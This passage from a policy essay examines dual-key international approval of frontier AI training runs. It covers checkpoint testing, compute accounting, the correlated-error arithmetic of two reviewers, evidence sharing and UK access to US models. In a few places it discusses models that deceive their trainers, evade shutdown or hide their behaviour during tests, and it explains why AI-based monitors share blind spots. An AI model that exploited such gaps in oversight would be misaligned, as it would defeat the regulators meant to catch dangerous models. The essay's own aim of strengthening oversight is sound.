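| Ceiling on compute | Accurate records of operations | A planned total below the ceiling | Yes |
| Catastrophic misuse | Protection for A's own public | Forecasts of biological and cyber capabilities, and a point at which training stops | No, because the same attack could hurt people in A and abroad |
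| Loss of control | Staff and equipment that can halt the run | Tests for deception and for attempts to evade shutdown | No, because both depend on the same safeguards |
| Theft of the model | A secure data centre and vetted staff | A minimum level of security | No, because A guards the site but a stolen model can travel anywhere |

Reviewing security against theft is especially hard to divide between A and the agency. Belfield cites a five-level scale of security from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a site can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top two levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. The agency has an interest in preventing theft because a thief could use the model against any country. But B may be one of the states most likely to attempt the theft, and a full description of the site's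 defences would help it. The agency could set the required level and let A certify that the site meets it, but then it would have to trust A on one of the most important points.

A strict division would also cause trouble for A's regulator. If an epidemic planned with the model's help killed people in A, the regulator would struggle to justify having left biological risks to the international agency. It seems better to let A's regulator refuse on any ground in A's law, and the agency only on the grounds listed in the treaty. Both would then review the gravest hazards, but the agency would have no say over A's copyright rules and would not have to decide whether the world needs another large model. Santer drew a similar limit in 1995, when he told the European Parliament that it was not the Commission's job to judge whether the French nuclear tests were advisable, as European Sources Online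 reported.

### What reviewers can know before the run and during it

Before the example run begins, reviewers can check its planned size, its training data, the model's design, the site's security and the company's plans for stopping the run. They can also examine a forecast of the model's performance. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, let a developer estimate a model's overall error from the amount of computation and data, then use that estimate to predict scores on some tests. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that these methods may not reveal abilities that appear suddenly. Reviewers also cannot test at this stage whether the model will deceive its trainers.

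The reviewers can answer the first group of questions before the run starts, but should leave the second until there is something to test. *Certified Safe* describes a five-phase process of this kind, in which a single imaginary American regulator approves each step. In the first phase, the developer discusses its ideas with the regulator and reports how much compute it plans to use. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the developer must apply for a training authorisation in the second phase. In the application, it describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts the model's capabilities at various points, and explains the safety measures and the data centre's security. These protections must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast.

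During training, the third phase, the developer periodically saves a copy of the unfinished model, known as a checkpoint, and tests it. Each forecast comes with a range of acceptable results. Suppose the developer forecasts that after 30 days the model will solve 40% to 50% of a set of difficult laboratory problems, but it solves 65%. The developer must then revise its forecasts for the rest of the run. Even if it can't explain the surprise, the regulator can regain some confidence if the new forecasts prove accurate.

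If the revised forecasts point to a much more capable model, the developer must strengthen its safety and security measures. A board of officials and independent experts can also pause training. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that already matches the world's best a third of the way through training and is expected to improve much more. The board can also pause a run that would probably not have been authorised under the new forecasts. In the fourth phase, the finished model undergoes the tests that determine whether the developer may release it. The fifth phase is monitoring after release.

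The developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because it has to pay for unnecessary protections if it predicts too much capability and risks a pause if it predicts too little. But it could make its ranges so wide that no result would fall outside them. *Certified Safe* accepts wide ranges for very novel models, provided the developer narrows them as training proceeds. Reviewers would need the power to reject a forecast of 20% to 90% for vagueness alone.

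Testing also takes time, and training can continue meanwhile because a checkpoint is only a copy of the model. If a full set of tests took ten days, the example run would perform another 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations before the results arrived, which is more than the threshold for entering the *Certified Safe* process. The proposal suggests running simpler tests very often and the full set less often. The authorities could also require training to stop at two or three major checkpoints, and the 320,000 chips would sit idle or do other work until the results were ready.

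A dual-key system needs a rule for how often both authorities must consent. If both had to consent at every checkpoint, B could obstruct the run at each one. A more practical rule would let training continue while results stayed within approved ranges, and would require both authorities to consent again if a result fell outside them. The agency would then have to set the ranges for misuse and loss of control before the run began, when it knew least about the model.

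### Where one run ends

Under InforMEA's text of CITES, every consignment needs its own permits, and an export permit lasts six months. Unlike a crate of orchids, a training run increasingly lacks an obvious beginning and end. Developers first train a model on a vast collection of text and other material, and then refine it. Much of the refinement uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can continue this refinement indefinitely, including after release.

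*Certified Safe* treats initial training and all later refinement as one run, which ends with a final version. After release, a developer that wants to adjust the model to fix a safety problem has to notify the regulator. The model stays in use while the regulator has some of the tests repeated, with the number depending on the size of the change. This is sensible for small repairs, and *Certified Safe* assumes that initial training uses the vast majority of the compute.

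Continuous reinforcement learning could undermine that assumption. Suppose that, after the example run, the company spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations a week on the same model. No single week comes near either threshold, but the additions total 1.04 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, about as much as the original run. A company could also avoid the 10²⁷ threshold by splitting the training into ten runs of 10²⁶ operations, each beginning where the last one stopped.

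Regulators could prevent this by adding up all the operations that have gone into a model, whenever they took place. But once a model had passed 10²⁷, every later change would need consent from both authorities, even an urgent repair to a security flaw. CITES addresses a similar problem for some species taken at sea by allowing one certificate to cover a stated number of specimens for up to a year. The two authorities could likewise approve a total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations for the example model. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations a week, the company could train for ten more weeks before it had to apply again.

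The approved ranges for test results would have to stay in force alongside the limit on computing operations, because a short period of reinforcement learning might add more dangerous skill than a long one. An unexpected jump in the results would then reopen the approval decision, however little compute had caused it.

It is less clear what to do when an approved model helps to train another. If the company uses it to write training material for a new model, the new run may use far fewer than 10²⁷ operations and still pass on much of the old model's ability. Counting the old model's operations towards the new total would bring such runs under review. But nearly every new model would soon have a very large model in its ancestry, and two authorities set up to review a handful of runs would have to review almost all of them.

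## Whether a second reviewer catches what the first misses

Under a dual-key rule, A's regulator and the agency would both check the example run for risks of catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The agency's review adds safety only if it catches dangers that A's regulator misses, which depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one person can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

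Dual-key approval is a two-level hierarchy, in which a training run needs both regulators' approval. If companies can move their data centres, national licensing alone is closer to a polyarchy, in which one country's approval is enough. Suppose two countries each have a regulator that misses 10% of dangerous runs, and the regulators err independently. A company could then get a dangerous run past at least one regulator 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time, but past both only 0.1² = 1% of the time.

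Extra reviews cost money. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed that cost against the benefit of fewer mistakes and found that the best number of reviewers varies with the circumstances. Their theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer two keys to one or three.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Engineers often multiply the failure rates of two parts to estimate the chance that both will fail. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, they put the chance of both failing at one in 100 million. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that this holds only if the failures are independent. In June 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because each had produced a number too large for it to handle, and the rocket broke up.

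Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer misses a given hazard, and suppose that it is the same for both reviewers. Let *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. At *ρ* = 0, one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's. At *ρ* = 1, they always miss the same hazards. The chance that both miss is:

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If two reviewers each miss a problem with probability *q*, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *q*². If their misses are not independent, the probability that both miss it is *q*² plus the covariance, which measures how much more often they miss together than they would by chance.

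If each reviewer misses 10% of hazards (*q* = 10%) and their misses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), 1% of hazards get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% get past both. The international agency would then catch 45% of the hazards that the national regulator missed, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

The reviewers may also become less careful because each knows that the other is checking. If both miss rates rise to 25%, the joint miss rate at *ρ* = 0.5 is 15.6%, which is higher than the miss rate of one careful reviewer alone.

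| Each reviewer's miss rate | Both miss, *ρ* = 0 | Both miss, *ρ* = 0.2 | Both miss, *ρ* = 0.5 | Both miss, *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 10% | 15.6% | 25% |

Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of problems. Two less careful reviewers whose misses are correlated at *ρ* = 0.5 will together miss more than that once each misses more than about 17%. If their misses are independent, the threshold is almost 32%.

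The second key also blocks more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, two independent reviewers together block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If their wrong refusals are correlated at *ρ* = 0.5, this falls to about 7.4%, because both reviewers wrongly refuse some of the same runs.

Suppose that regulators receive 200 applications, of which 20 are dangerous. With independent errors, adding the agency stops 1.8 more dangerous runs on average and blocks 8.55 more safe ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, both numbers halve. Correlation reduces both effects, but if wrong refusals are as correlated as misses, the agency still blocks 4.75 more safe runs for each extra dangerous run it stops.

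On these figures, the agency's key is worthwhile if allowing a dangerous run does more than 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If one application in 100 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 52 times. A catastrophe could easily be that much worse than a blocked training run. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the reviews and assumes that neither reviewer becomes less careful. Nobody has measured any of these error rates for AI training runs.

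A's regulator could also stop more dangerous runs by being stricter. Suppose it gives each run a danger score and refuses every run above a cut-off, and the scores for safe and dangerous runs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If it lowered the cut-off until it refused 9.75% of safe runs, it would still miss about 5% of dangerous ones. Two independent reviewers would miss 1% while refusing the same share of safe runs. At *ρ* = 0.5 the gap is much smaller, with the pair missing 5.5% and an equally restrictive single regulator about 7%.

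### Leaving it to the other reviewer

People often do less when they think somebody else will do the job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to American nuclear sites, which had rushed to add guards after the attacks of September 2001, and warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

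Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes three ways Sagan thought extra guards could make a site less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers and disable the whole force. Guards might slacken because they relied on one another. Or the people running the site might take more risks because they felt safer. A dual-key system could have the same problems. Every office that held details of the data centre's defences could leak them, each authority could leave the hardest questions to the other, and the company could attempt a riskier run because two authorities had approved it.

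*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the psychologist and designer Don Norman, describes the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspects that a smaller number would have been more likely to notice the error. That is plausible, but one failure cannot show how a smaller group would have done.

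Sagan's own illustration is less discouraging for two reviewers than for a larger group. As *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes it, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, effectiveness falls to zero. But two guards would each be 60% effective and, if their failures were otherwise independent, would together stop 1 − 0.4² = 84% of attacks, compared with 75% for one guard.

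Bunn also notes that there were no public data on how strong these effects are, and that some effects work the other way. Guards may run away if they feel hopelessly outnumbered but stand and fight if they have enough support. Similarly, an official in A might find it easier to refuse a politically important run if the agency was likely to refuse it too.

Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Infiltrators made security worse as the force grew, but riskier behaviour alone did not. Slackening wasted effort and increased the damage infiltrators did. But the simulation relies mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true.

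### What happens when two nurses check a medicine

Hospitals provide better data, because many of them require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses did some kind of double check almost every time, but they checked independently for only 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as what was in the syringe.

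Where policy required nurses to double-check a dose, doing so made no clear difference. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison is imprecise because few doses went without a full double check. Where the check was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, so more careful nurses may also have checked more often.

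A randomised trial gives stronger support for double-checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks in a simulated emergency. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, reports the detection rates in its article *Independent Double Checks*. Single checks caught 54% of wrong vials and double checks caught all of them. For doses that were wrong for the patient's weight, detection rose from 9% to 33%.

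Two nurses working independently at the single-check rates would have caught about 79% of the wrong vials and 17% of the wrong doses. The pairs did better, perhaps because discussion helped or because nurses in a simulation are unusually alert, but they still missed two-thirds of the dosing errors. Finding a wrong vial mainly means comparing labels, while finding a wrong dose takes a calculation and some judgement. For the example run, checking the planned number of operations is more like comparing labels, and forecasting loss of control is more like checking a dose, though much harder.

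An older comparison on real wards found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. On those figures, the second nurse removed about 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. ISMP cites much better results from pharmacies, including a study in which independent checks detected 95% of dispensing errors.

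Reviewers of research on double-checking medication disagree about whether it shows that a second check helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) examined 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checks were better than one. It rated three as good quality. One found a significant benefit, one found none, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* disputes this count and says both of the good studies of effectiveness favoured double-checking. Neither interpretation gives much support to a second check that is called independent but isn't.

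*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies of what affects whether nurses carry out the second check, and four of ways to make them do it more often. The reasons for skipping it included interruptions, heavy workloads, a shortage of colleagues and a belief that the risk was low. The review also cites earlier work suggesting that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. A new international agency could be similarly hesitant to question a well-funded national regulator.

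### The Boeing 737 MAX

When another authority has already certified an aircraft, a country's aviation regulator often examines selected features and accepts that authority's findings on the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it later that month.

The aircraft's new engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. During development Boeing gave the software much more power to move the tail, but did not treat an unwanted activation as potentially catastrophic in its safety analysis.

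The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the documents Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA's findings also lacked that evaluation.

MCAS, an automated flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly forced the nose down on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Many countries had approved the MAX, but their approvals gave much less assurance than the same number of separate investigations would have.

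The foreign authorities became more useful once they stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union grounded it on 12 March, a day before the United States. EASA then did its own assessment, including test flights. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. EASA cleared it ten weeks later and added conditions, such as a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

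EASA did its later work when everyone already knew where to look, so that work does not prove that an independent review would have found the fault in 2017. But a review that mostly accepted the FAA's findings had little chance of finding it. An agency that accepted A's assessment of the example run would be in the same position as EASA in 2017, even though it had the legal power to refuse.

### When both reviewers use the same kind of AI

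A's regulator and the agency may also miss the same problem if they use similar language models in their reviews. Either might use these models to read thousands of test transcripts, look for signs of deception or check the company's safety argument.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.742 to 0.822 and averaged 0.771. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left it about as high. The paper cites earlier research that put the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

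If two automated reviewers missed hazards with a correlation of 0.771 and each missed 10%, both would miss 7.9%, so the second would catch only about a fifth of what got past the first. Forecasting errors are an imperfect guide to missed hazards, however. When something happens that nobody expected, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately. A dangerous ability in a checkpoint, by contrast, is already there to find, at least in principle.

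Buying software from different companies may help the two regulators avoid making the same errors, but probably not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same errors if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture, or if they were individually more accurate. Both regulators would want the most accurate model available, which could make shared errors more likely.

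*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

But a majority vote is a poor comparison for dual-key approval. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so there was usually a dissenter who was right. A veto lets one correct objection stop a dangerous run even if everyone else is wrong, but it also lets one incorrect objection stop a safe run, and with 15 vetoes hardly any run would start. The 87% figure also cannot substitute for *ρ*, because it measures which mistake models make when they fail, not how often they fail together.

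Two human teams could share a blind spot even if neither used software. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them. Reviewers of frontier AI know much less about which harms to look for or how to measure them. Requiring approval from both teams will not reveal a hazard that neither has thought of.

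### Making the reviews more independent

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) distinguishes random slips, such as a mistake in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing drug label. A second person will usually catch a slip, but the same label may mislead both people. In reviews of training runs, a poorly designed test or an assumption in the company's application could mislead both authorities in the same way. The two authorities should therefore use different tests for the hazards they both examine.

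A's regulator could observe how a checkpoint behaves when it has an opportunity to deceive its operators, while agency staff studied the computations inside the model. A model that concealed its behaviour during the first kind of test might still show signs of deception in the second. The authorities should also test different situations and use different AI software to mark the results. If both use the same checklist, neither is likely to notice what it omits. However, a common checklist would be easier to administer, and checklists can work very well. In one simulation that ISMP cites, a specific prompt to verify the patient's identity raised a second nurse's detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80%. The authorities could share a short list of essential checks and each add tests of their own.

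Separate staff would help for the same reason. If the agency borrows A's testers, or both authorities hire the same contractor, the second review will probably rest on the same assumptions as the first. Complete separation may be impractical because few people have the necessary skills, but the agency could at least keep anyone who worked on A's review off its own and recruit some specialists from other fields.

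Each team should also write down its findings before it sees the other's. It could send a dated document, listing its main concerns and a provisional decision, to an official who keeps it sealed until both have arrived. The teams could then compare their findings and explain any differences. This would prevent A's regulator from influencing the agency at the start, while keeping the benefit of discussion that the simulated emergency may have shown. The agency would have to review runs that A was going to refuse, but the extra work would be modest, since A would refuse 27 of the 200 applications in the example.

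Regulators could find out whether these measures worked by sending both authorities applications that contained deliberate flaws. Hospital researchers have run similar tests with planted medication errors, and American nuclear sites hold mock attacks. If each authority missed ten of 100 planted flaws, both would miss about one of the same flaws if their misses were independent, and five or six if their misses were correlated at *ρ* = 0.5.

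## Sharing evidence between the two reviewers

Almost all the evidence about the example run would be in country A, with the company or A's regulator. The agency could access it in several ways. The company could send both authorities the same file, and each could review it alone. The authorities could also review the file at the same time and exchange questions. Or the agency could read the finished assessment from A's regulator and do little work of its own. Medicines regulators have tried all of these, and nuclear regulators have tried the second.

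### One file for several regulators

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in several countries writes most of its application once. In 2000, regulators and drug makers from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on the Common Technical Document, a standard layout with five modules. The first contains forms and labelling specific to each country. The other four contain summaries, manufacturing details, laboratory and animal studies, and human trials.

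The layout specifies where the evidence goes, but not how much a regulator needs or what to conclude from it. It doesn't help either reviewer read faster, but it saves the company a lot of rewriting and lets the two reviewers discuss the same page.

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began Project Orbis, in which regulators from several countries review the same cancer drug at about the same time. They hold joint calls and discuss what to ask the company, but each makes its own decision. The first case was a combination of lenvatinib and pembrolizumab for advanced cancer of the womb lining. The United States, Australia and Canada all approved it on 17 September 2019.

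In its account of the first year, the FDA counted 60 applications, covering 16 projects, and 38 approvals. The median application reached the partner regulators 0.6 months after it reached the FDA. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners, so the extra reviews added very little to the wait. But these medians cover only successful applications, and the FDA selects promising drugs for the programme, so they are weak evidence of how long two authorities take when they disagree. Even 4.4 months is longer than the whole example run.

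The BWRX-300, a small nuclear reactor designed by GE Hitachi, is a slower case. Ontario Power Generation wanted to build one at Darlington in Canada, and the Tennessee Valley Authority wanted one at Clinch River in the United States. The two countries' nuclear regulators, which had agreed in 2019 to cooperate on such designs, examined the same technical papers from the designer. They published joint reports on where they agreed and where their national rules differed, but the reports did not bind either regulator's licensing decision.

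The Ontario company applied for its construction licence at the end of October 2022, and the Canadian regulator granted it just over 29 months later, on 4 April 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied in May 2025, and the American regulator accepted the application in July and set a 17-month review schedule. The shared work may explain part of the difference, but the design was also more mature by then and the US government was pressing for faster licensing.

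### Relying on somebody else's assessment

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses some medicines, mainly for countries whose regulators have few staff. Under its collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2012, the manufacturer lets WHO give a national regulator its full assessment and inspection reports in confidence. The manufacturer also declares that the product is the same one WHO assessed. The national regulator can still refuse the product, and it aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time the company spends answering questions.

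Relying on another reviewer's assessment makes sense for a regulator that would otherwise repeat the work badly or leave the application in a queue. But under the WHO procedure, national regulators rely on an international body that has no medicine to sell. If the agency relied on A's assessment of the example run, it would inherit A's bias and mistakes, much as foreign regulators inherited the FAA's mistakes on the 737 MAX.

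The manufacturer's declaration is worth copying, though. The company behind the example run could declare that it had given both authorities the same version of its application, so that A's regulator could not approve one plan while the agency reviewed another.

### The file for the example run

An application for the example run could follow the layout for medicines fairly closely.

| Part of the file | Contents | What A would probably want to withhold from the agency |
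|---|---|---|
| National forms | Insurance, planning consents, power supply | Nothing, though the agency would not need most of it |
| Summary | Planned operations, dates, main hazards and the company's argument that it can control them | Very little |
| Building the model | Design, sources of data, training methods | Training methods |
| Tests of earlier and smaller models | Forecasts of capability, results on cyber attack, biology and deception, past incidents | Unrepaired software flaws and details of biological procedures |
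| Conduct of the run | Site security, dates of checkpoints, conditions for stopping, arrangements for testing | The weights of each checkpoint and the layout of the site's defences |

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model, so A would have good reason to keep them from an agency with B on its board. Before the run starts, the only weights to steal are those of earlier models, so the training methods may be the more valuable secret. A description of a more efficient method could let B train a comparable model with much less compute, perhaps fewer than 10²⁷ operations.

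The cyber and biological findings are dangerous in a different way, because they could help anyone who wanted to do harm. If an earlier model has found a flaw in software that hospitals use, an attacker who reads the test report will know where to look until somebody repairs the flaw. A report on a biology test may contain the instructions that the reviewers hope the model cannot produce. These dangers could also give A an excuse to withhold software flaws that it might want to keep for its own intelligence services.

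Unfortunately, these are the parts of the file the agency most needs. It could hardly judge the risk of catastrophic misuse without the cyber and biological results.

### Britain's access to American models

Britain and the United States once shared this kind of work quite freely. In April 2024 they agreed to develop safety tests together. That August, Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart when giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their models. The institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The American institute's agreements with the companies were not legally binding.

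Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), kept its early access well into 2026. In April the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) relied on AISI's tests to warn that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was unusually good at cyber attack. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release.

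Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and was working with the US government to widen access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Neither statement said that the White House had ordered the restriction.

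On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, both unnamed, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly made the request so that American systems could be secured before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's explanation: "Because they're American companies".

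A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The British government said on the record only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not reply.

It is unclear how firm the instruction was. Politico called it a request. A later Bloomberg article, carried by NDTV Profit, says the administration told the companies to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a ban and says it was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Bloomberg had reported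 that the company gave AISI no explanation.

AISI had also kept some access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that De Zoete wrote in his letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The American official also described the arrangement as existing policy for every new frontier model. The White House may therefore have wanted only to review models before AISI did.

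If the American review goes first, it could leave no time for a British review before release. If it takes its full 30 days and the company launches on day 31, British testers may receive the model no earlier than the company's customers do. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the American cybersecurity review is classified, so British testers could not count on reading its findings instead.

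The reversal also appeared first in a newspaper, when the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that the government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him crediting talks at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the king in Scotland.

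Narayan's speech confirmed less than the headlines suggested. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

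Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. So AISI had early access to at least one new OpenAI model after the reversal, though this does not establish whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

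The December results also give some idea of what Britain would have missed. AISI had spent five months building its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours the first time AISI used it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that both models carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before. AISI tested them without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, so a reviewer who had only the public version would probably have learned much less.

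AISI could not delay a launch, so its position was weaker than the agency's would be. Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without a British test and break no rule. Under dual-key approval, if A withheld the file, it would delay its own company's run. But A could also leave one alarming result out of a file that looked complete, and the agency might then consent to a run it would have refused. Whoever controls access to the evidence therefore has a good deal of control over the second review, even when the second reviewer has a veto.

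### Ways to show the evidence without giving it away

Testing at the developer's data centre would protect the weights. Agency staff would bring their own tests, run them on a checkpoint and leave with the results. They would need to know that the developer had given them the real checkpoint and not a less dangerous one, so the developer could register a hash of each checkpoint when saving it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one of the model's numbers would almost certainly produce a different string. Before testing, the staff could recompute the hash on equipment they trusted and compare it with the registered one. They would also need new questions for each visit, because the developer could train the model on any it had kept.

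The agency could have a small team review the training methods. A would vet the team's members, and they would face prosecution if they disclosed what they read. The team would report its conclusions to the board, and B's representative would vote without seeing the methods. B would have to trust the team, which would be hard if A had chosen it. Nuclear inspection has a similar difficulty, since a state can object to individual inspectors the IAEA proposes. A treaty could let A reject some names from a long list but require it to accept, say, ten from at least five countries.

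The biological findings can be shared as summaries. The board can learn that an earlier model helped twice as many novices complete a dangerous step without seeing the laboratory procedure. The cleared team should write the summary after reading the original results, because if A wrote it, the agency would again be relying on A's assessment.

Sharing findings about software flaws is mostly a matter of allowing time for repairs. Washington's stated reason for going first, to secure its own systems, is reasonable, and a treaty could give A a head start of perhaps two weeks. A would then have to show the findings to the cleared team, even if it had not finished the repairs. Without a fixed limit, A could extend the head start until the agency's review no longer mattered.

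Even so, A will sometimes insist on leaving a page blank. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country undergoing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. A dual-key treaty could require the same effort for each gap in the file and let the agency refuse consent if the substitute was inadequate.

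A would also have to change its export law. The American export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable and its Mythos-class models for everyone, as iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes. Similar controls could make it illegal for the company to answer the agency's questions unless the law made an exception for the agency.

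## When silence counts as approval

A dual-key rule requires both authorities to consent, but its drafters must also decide what happens if one of them doesn't answer. That authority may be short of staff, its board may be deadlocked, or a member may prefer delaying a run to openly refusing it. The three basic rules for handling silence differ in who has to act before the example run can start.

Under affirmative approval, the run is unlawful until both A's regulator and the agency approve it. Under objection-only review, the company tells the agency what it plans and can go ahead unless the agency objects. Under deemed approval, the agency has a deadline to decide, and if it misses it, the law treats its silence as approval.

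| Rule | What the agency must do for the run to start | What the agency must do to stop it | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative approval | Consent | Nothing | The run cannot start |
| Objection-only review | Nothing | Object | The run starts, either at once or after a waiting period |
| Deemed approval | Nothing, though an early yes lets the company start sooner | Refuse before the deadline | The run starts after the deadline |

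Objection-only review and deemed approval both put the burden of acting on the agency. The difference is mostly legal. Deemed approval gives the company a licence, which can carry conditions and which the agency may be able to withdraw, while objection-only review produces no licence.

European banking law uses objection-only review for some new bank branches. A large bank that wants to open a branch in another participating country notifies its national authority. According to a European Central Bank (ECB) decision, the branch may open unless the ECB decides otherwise within two months.

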